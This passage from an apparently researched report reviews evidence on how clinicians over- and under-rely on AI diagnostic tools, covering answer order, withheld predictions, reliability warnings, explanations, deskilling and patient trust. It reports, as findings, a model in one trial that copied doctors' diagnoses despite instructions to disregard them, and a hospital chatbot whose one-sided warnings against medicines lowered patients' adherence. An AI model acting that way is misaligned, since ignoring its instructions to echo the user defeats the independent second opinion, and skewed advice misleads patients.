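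*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's answers before or after giving their own. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Of these, 27 saw the model's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the software and could then revise them.

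| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

The trial did not separate the cases in which the model was wrong, so this result is limited evidence against having doctors judge first. The model performed better than the doctors on average, so whichever order led them to adopt more of its answers would raise their scores, but that would hurt them when the model was wrong. Everett and colleagues suspect that AI is more persuasive when doctors see its output first. Among doctors who answered before seeing the model's output, scores on those key decisions rose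 in 52 of 146 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

The trial provides more evidence about under-reliance. Doctors gained seven to ten points with AI, compared with almost nothing from GPT-4 in the 2023 trial, which used the same cases and marking scheme. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the structured workflow, because the model alone performed about as well in both trials. That is plausible, but the doctors were also more used to AI by then. The 75% baseline came from the answer-first group's own initial answers, so part of that group's gain may come from reconsidering the cases.

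When the doctor answered first, the model unexpectedly copied the doctor's diagnoses, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first and 3% of the time when the model answered first. A copied second opinion is of little use, so the software should keep the doctor's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

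Answering before the AI does also takes doctors longer. Those who followed the instructions averaged 723 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. The extra 92 seconds per case would add about an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 40 patients. A department may therefore want to require doctors to answer first only where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Withholding outputs that are probably wrong

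If software could detect when its answer was likely to mislead, it could withhold that answer and prompt the clinician to decide alone. Under this approach, which researchers call selective prediction, the software still shows its answer in most cases.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested selective prediction on 259 clinicians in nine US states, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure (a sudden, dangerous difficulty in breathing) and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. They assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

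These results are for conditions the model got wrong, except for a small share of correct predictions that the researchers withheld for realism.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. Clinicians who had no prediction for heart failure were more likely to leave it untreated than if they had never had the software. For a patient who can't breathe, this may be a worse mistake than giving unneeded treatment.

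Every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken a withheld prediction as a negative result, or that the diagnoses on the screen came to mind more easily than the one that was withheld. Tiredness could also explain part of the rise, because clinicians always reviewed the cases without AI first. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by only two points among those who had. Practice might therefore help, but the study was too small to establish this, and the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians.

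A hospital that adopts selective prediction should check the withheld cases for missed diagnoses. It could also have the software name each withheld condition and require the clinician to mark it yes or no before moving on.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. This gave the method an advantage, because software in clinical use would have to decide without knowing the correct diagnosis.

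A milder option is to leave the advice on the screen but make it less directive. A TIME essay proposes that a tool might highlight an area and prompt the doctor to check it carefully, instead of reporting a bleed. The essay's example of this design is a heart-attack tool at Apollo Hospitals in India that breaks a patient's risk score down into the factors behind it, but the example does not show whether the design works.

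A related idea did badly in a trial. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care doctors received difficult sepsis cases and a model that often gave poor advice on them. A doctor who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen the best treatment 31.8% of the time.

| What the doctor saw | Best treatment chosen |
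|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no AI, but the single recommendation was significantly better than the list of options to avoid. When the recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, that was much better than the one recommended. Several wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. Doctors who saw several options sometimes found them confusing. So vaguer advice is not necessarily safer, at least for specialists working on cases they know to be hard.

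### Reliability signals for individual cases

Software can also keep showing its output and add a warning when that output looks doubtful. Hospitals can rarely see how a commercial tool reaches its answer, so in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a warning system that doesn't need this information. At Stanford, they trained five models to detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, the same task a commercial tool was performing. Each scan goes to the tool and to all five models. The more models agree with the tool, the more confident the radiologist can be in its answer.

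The team ran the system on 2,919 old scans.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

This separation is useful, but the 138 shared errors are a problem. The published counts imply that the tool missed 532 of the 1,315 scans with bleeding, and in 117 of those misses all five models agreed that there was no bleeding. In those cases, a radiologist would have received the strongest possible reassurance that there was no bleed. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, which people also find hard to interpret.

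The usefulness of the warnings depends on how common bleeding is. If 5% of scans show bleeding, many of the tool's positive results are false, so a warning about a positive result is usually justified. Warnings on positive results improved accuracy by 38% and caused false alarms in 0.14% of cases. Negative results are nearly always right at that prevalence, and warnings on them improved accuracy by only 0.41% and caused false alarms in 1.4% of cases. A hospital might reasonably use the warnings only for positive results in an outpatient clinic, and for both positive and negative results in a unit where bleeding is common.

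All these gains assume that a radiologist who receives a warning always finds the right answer. The study shows that the signal can identify doubtful outputs, but no radiologists took part, so it did not test whether they would act on the signal well. In the Stanford policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) nevertheless state that the system can reduce radiologists' mental workload. Showing this would require a trial with radiologists. The brief also reports that the system's performance varied with patients' sex, age and race.

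Evidence from human users is limited, but in the pharmacist experiment described earlier, displaying the AI's uncertainty protected users against some bad advice. However, clinicians can also defer to a confidence signal. After introducing one, a hospital should calculate the wrong-advice acceptance rate separately for outputs marked as reliable, because the signal makes errors in those outputs harder to catch.

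### Why explanations can raise trust without improving judgement

Having an AI tool explain its advice may not help clinicians spot its errors. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on the step-by-step reasoning that language models display, almost every kind of explanation that researchers have tested changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

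The reason is that the tool explains both its right and its wrong answers, and if the explanations sound equally good, they make both more convincing. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases that each need a yes-or-no answer, an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and of wrong advice from 40% to 60%.

| | Mistakes without explanation | Mistakes with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right in 900 cases | 220 | 150 |
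| Tool right in 600 cases | 280 | 300 |

Clinicians have become worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 30. They still make fewer mistakes with an accurate tool, because most of the extra advice they accept is right, but the same explanation does harm with the weaker tool. Explanations can therefore improve average accuracy, as they did in the experiment with radiologists and step-by-step reasoning, while making over-reliance worse.

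An explanation helps clinicians tell correct AI answers from wrong ones only if it looks different when the answer is wrong and they have time to notice. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. A pneumothorax tool that traces the edge of the collapsed lung is easy to check, because a radiologist can see within seconds whether the line follows a skin fold instead. A heatmap covering the whole upper chest doesn't save that effort, since the radiologist still has to search the area.

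*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that a generated explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so it is another output to verify, which clinicians may not have time to do during an urgent procedure. Lay people showed more automation bias when they saw explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

### Practice with planted errors, and more time

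A department that tests its staff with planted errors can also teach with them, by going through the missed ones afterwards. The tool's own past mistakes make the best material, because radiologists who learn that it overlooks small pneumothoraces in patients lying flat know where to look harder. The Association of American Medical Colleges reports that medical students at the University of Missouri may have to work out which parts of an AI's output are accurate and which are invented, but its article gives no results.

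The AI-literacy trial gives some reason for caution, because 20 hours of training did not protect those doctors from planted errors. That course was general, and drills on one tool's known faults might work better. But staff who have just spent an afternoon with a tool that is wrong one time in four may distrust one that is wrong one time in 50. If their right-advice rejection rate rises over the next month, the drills have made them too distrustful.

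Giving clinicians more time per case could help them avoid both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of what ophthalmologists think of software features that counter anchoring, cites an argument that anchoring, or relying on the first answer seen, is a sensible response to limited time and attention. *SimClinician* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted diagnosis in mental health, cites evidence that doctors under mental strain are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, which sometimes harms the patient. Neither claim establishes how much two extra minutes per case would help. A department could find out by shortening the case lists for a random half of its sessions and comparing how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice in the two halves.

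### Helping clinicians use good advice

If an audit finds that clinicians reject too much correct advice, the usual suggestion is to give them feedback on the cases where the tool was right. However, a radiologist who sees only those cases will learn to accept every flag. If a radiologist rejected 50 flags in six months and 12 were correct, the fair summary is "12 of the 50 flags you rejected were correct", with examples of both correct and incorrect flags so that the radiologist can look for what distinguishes them.

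Telling doctors their patients' outcomes may not be enough. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors learned what happened to every patient and still believed a meaningless AI label, because they did not compare recovery rates between the groups. Feedback should therefore include this comparison. The evidence that feedback remedies under-reliance is indirect, and there is better evidence for the structured comparison of the doctor's and the model's answers used in the Everett trial.

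Another option is to have a colleague check every rejected flag. The pneumothorax tool in the first section flagged 135 of 1,000 X-rays and was wrong on 95 of those flags, so this would mean about 100 second readings instead of 1,000.

Some clinicians may keep overriding a tool that is better than they are. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a JAMA article, warns that physician supervision may sometimes lower accuracy, and advises hospitals to consider whether a tool will work alone or with clinician review. That risk is a good reason to ask for a second opinion before an override in the kinds of case where overrides have mostly been wrong. It doesn't justify removing the clinician wherever a tool scores higher in a test, since somebody still has to notice when the tool stops working.

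### Regular work without AI

No hospital can preserve every skill, so it has to choose which ones to maintain. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and that part of the job is to decide which skills clinicians need to keep. Regular practice is easiest to justify for skills that a patient may need within minutes, before anyone can call in an expert.

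The usual remedy is to schedule some work with the tool switched off. Departments that already do this to measure unassisted performance also give their clinicians practice. The colonoscopy evidence for this remedy is mixed. After they began using AI, the Polish endoscopists still did nearly half their colonoscopies without it, yet their unassisted detection rate fell. If that was a loss of skill or care, this much practice did not prevent it. The Japanese hospital kept AI out of half its rooms, and its endoscopists showed no decline over three years. Neither study compared different amounts of AI-free work, so they don't show whether one day in ten would be enough.

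A hospital group could test whether AI-free days preserve clinical skill by giving some sites one such day in ten and others one in three, then comparing their unassisted results after a year. Without such a comparison, a department with steady results won't know whether the AI-free days helped or its staff would have kept their skills anyway. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, a Vietnamese news article, says that no clinical trial has shown that any strategy prevents deskilling.

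Hospitals are nonetheless adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that every AI tool at Banner Health, a US hospital system, goes through a review before it reaches trainees.

AAMC describes a medical school teacher at George Washington University who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and another at the University of Georgia whose guidance tells students to think for themselves before checking AI. It reports no outcomes for either. Other schools use AI to create more practice. At Johns Hopkins, students work through AI-generated cases and then defend their decisions to the software, and at New York University an AI tool listens to residents' conversations with patients and gives feedback on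 their communication (UW School of Medicine and Public Health, *Questions on AI in education*, 2026). An article in JMIR, a digital health journal, describes a teacher who adapted an AI coach to lead students through a reflective exercise instead of banning AI for the assignment. The teacher was still reviewing the results.

#### When trainees should get access

An interviewee in another AAMC article argues that the right decision for a practising doctor may be the wrong one for a trainee. Trainees should learn to write notes before they use note-drafting software, and should list possible diagnoses themselves before they see the AI's list. The interviewee would prefer tools that prompt trainees for their answer and then criticise it.

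The experiment with high school mathematics students gives this some support, because only the students whose AI solved the problems for them did worse when they later worked without it. It is uncertain whether the result applies to doctors in training, but the idea is easy to try.

A department could give trainees access to the tool when they reach a set standard instead of on a set date. For example, a trainee might have to reach a certain score on 200 unaided X-rays before the tool's flags appear on their screen. Patients can still have the tool's protection in the meantime, because the supervising radiologist can see the flags and check them against the trainee's report. However, trainees also have to learn to work with the tool, and a long delay would leave them little time to do so under supervision.

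### What aviation did about manual flying

Airlines faced this problem long before hospitals did, because pilots who mostly fly on autopilot get little practice at flying by hand. Robert Wachter points out in AAMC's article that pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. They also continue to practise manual landings, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026). In 2013 the US aviation regulator advised but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

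Whether these measures work is harder to establish. Passing a test shows that a pilot has the skill that day, but it does not show that regular testing preserved it, and airlines have no untested group of pilots for comparison. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Medicine may be similar. If so, endoscopists would lose the habit of searching carefully before they lost their skill in handling the scope, and a test of manual technique would miss the loss.

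Several differences make aviation's methods hard to copy, most importantly the risk of practising without automation. On a clear day, a pilot can land by hand at almost no extra risk to passengers, but a doctor who switches off a detection tool may miss something it would have found. Simulators can replace some of that practice, but a video test for endoscopists covers only part of their job, whereas a flight simulator reproduces nearly all of a pilot's.

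Detection tools also fail differently from autopilots. When an autopilot disconnects, an alarm sounds and the pilot knows to take over. A detection tool gives no alarm when it misses a cancer, so even a doctor who is fully able to work alone may not realise that they need to. Simulator training of the kind pilots receive would therefore prepare a department better for an outage than for silent errors.

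Pilots must pass checks to keep flying, so airlines have to pay for the time this takes. Doctors have no equivalent test of their work without AI. Wachter suggests that AI tools should sometimes test or coach their users instead of only giving answers. This would fit practice into the working day, but researchers would still have to show that it preserves skill.

### When patients lose trust

Before a hospital tries to restore patients' trust, it should check whether its own AI tool caused the loss of trust. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a large field experiment at a Chinese hospital that randomly gave some patients access to an AI chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot routinely cautioned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Patients with access were less satisfied with their visit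 and less likely to follow the doctor's advice. A hospital that introduced an AI tool in the same year that its patients started using chatbots could easily blame its own tool for the chatbots' effects. Asking patients whether they had consulted a chatbot before the visit would help separate the effects of the two.

If the hospital's tool seems to be the cause, two remedies are worth trying. One is a better explanation from the clinician of what the tool did and what the clinician did. The explanation has to be true, and a patient learns more from "The software marked this area, and I had already seen it" than from a leaflet about algorithms. Schaffernak and colleagues' experiment supports this approach, since trust was higher when the doctor formed a judgement before seeing the AI's diagnosis, but its participants only imagined being patients.

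The other remedy is to give patients a real choice about whether AI is used in their care. A patient who can refuse AI note-taking only by waiting three weeks for another doctor does not have one. This choice is easy to provide for note-drafting software, because the doctor can type the notes instead. It is harder for a tool that sorts every scan in the department, and a hospital that cannot offer an opt-out should tell patients so rather than ask for consent when it would ignore a refusal. Whether trust in the doctor and the hospital recovers, including among patients who refuse, is a better measure of success than the number of refusals, because some patients will use a choice they did not have before.

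### Matching the finding to a first remedy

| Finding | Likely causes | First remedy | Evidence | Measurement that would show whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians follow wrong advice | Output appears before they have judged; too little time | Record a first answer in high-risk cases | Mixed: works in some single decisions, failed in psychiatric risk assessment | Wrong-advice acceptance rate, with right-advice rejection as a check |
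| The tool's errors cluster in recognisable cases | Unusual patients or poor images | Warn about those outputs or withhold them | Experiment by Jabbour and colleagues: fewer unneeded treatments than with wrong advice, no fewer missed ones | Missed diagnoses in the withheld cases |
| Clinicians reject right advice | Bad early experience; heavy workload | Compare both answers side by side; give balanced feedback | Trial by Everett and colleagues for comparison; indirect for feedback | Right-advice rejection rate, with wrong-advice acceptance as a check |
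| Unassisted results and test scores both fall | Lost skill | Teaching, simulation and regular AI-free work | Weak and mixed | Repeat test with new cases of similar difficulty |
| Unassisted results fall but test scores hold | Less careful work when the tool is off | Second reader and a clear notice that the tool is off | Little direct evidence | Detection rate in AI-off sessions |
| Trainees cannot work alone | AI gave the answer from the start | Own answer first; access after reaching a standard | Indirect, mainly from other kinds of learner | Unaided score compared with earlier trainees |
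| Patients' trust falls | Doubts about who made the decision; outside chatbots | Truthful account of the doctor's role; a real choice | Imagined consultations | Same trust questionnaire in clinics with and without the change |
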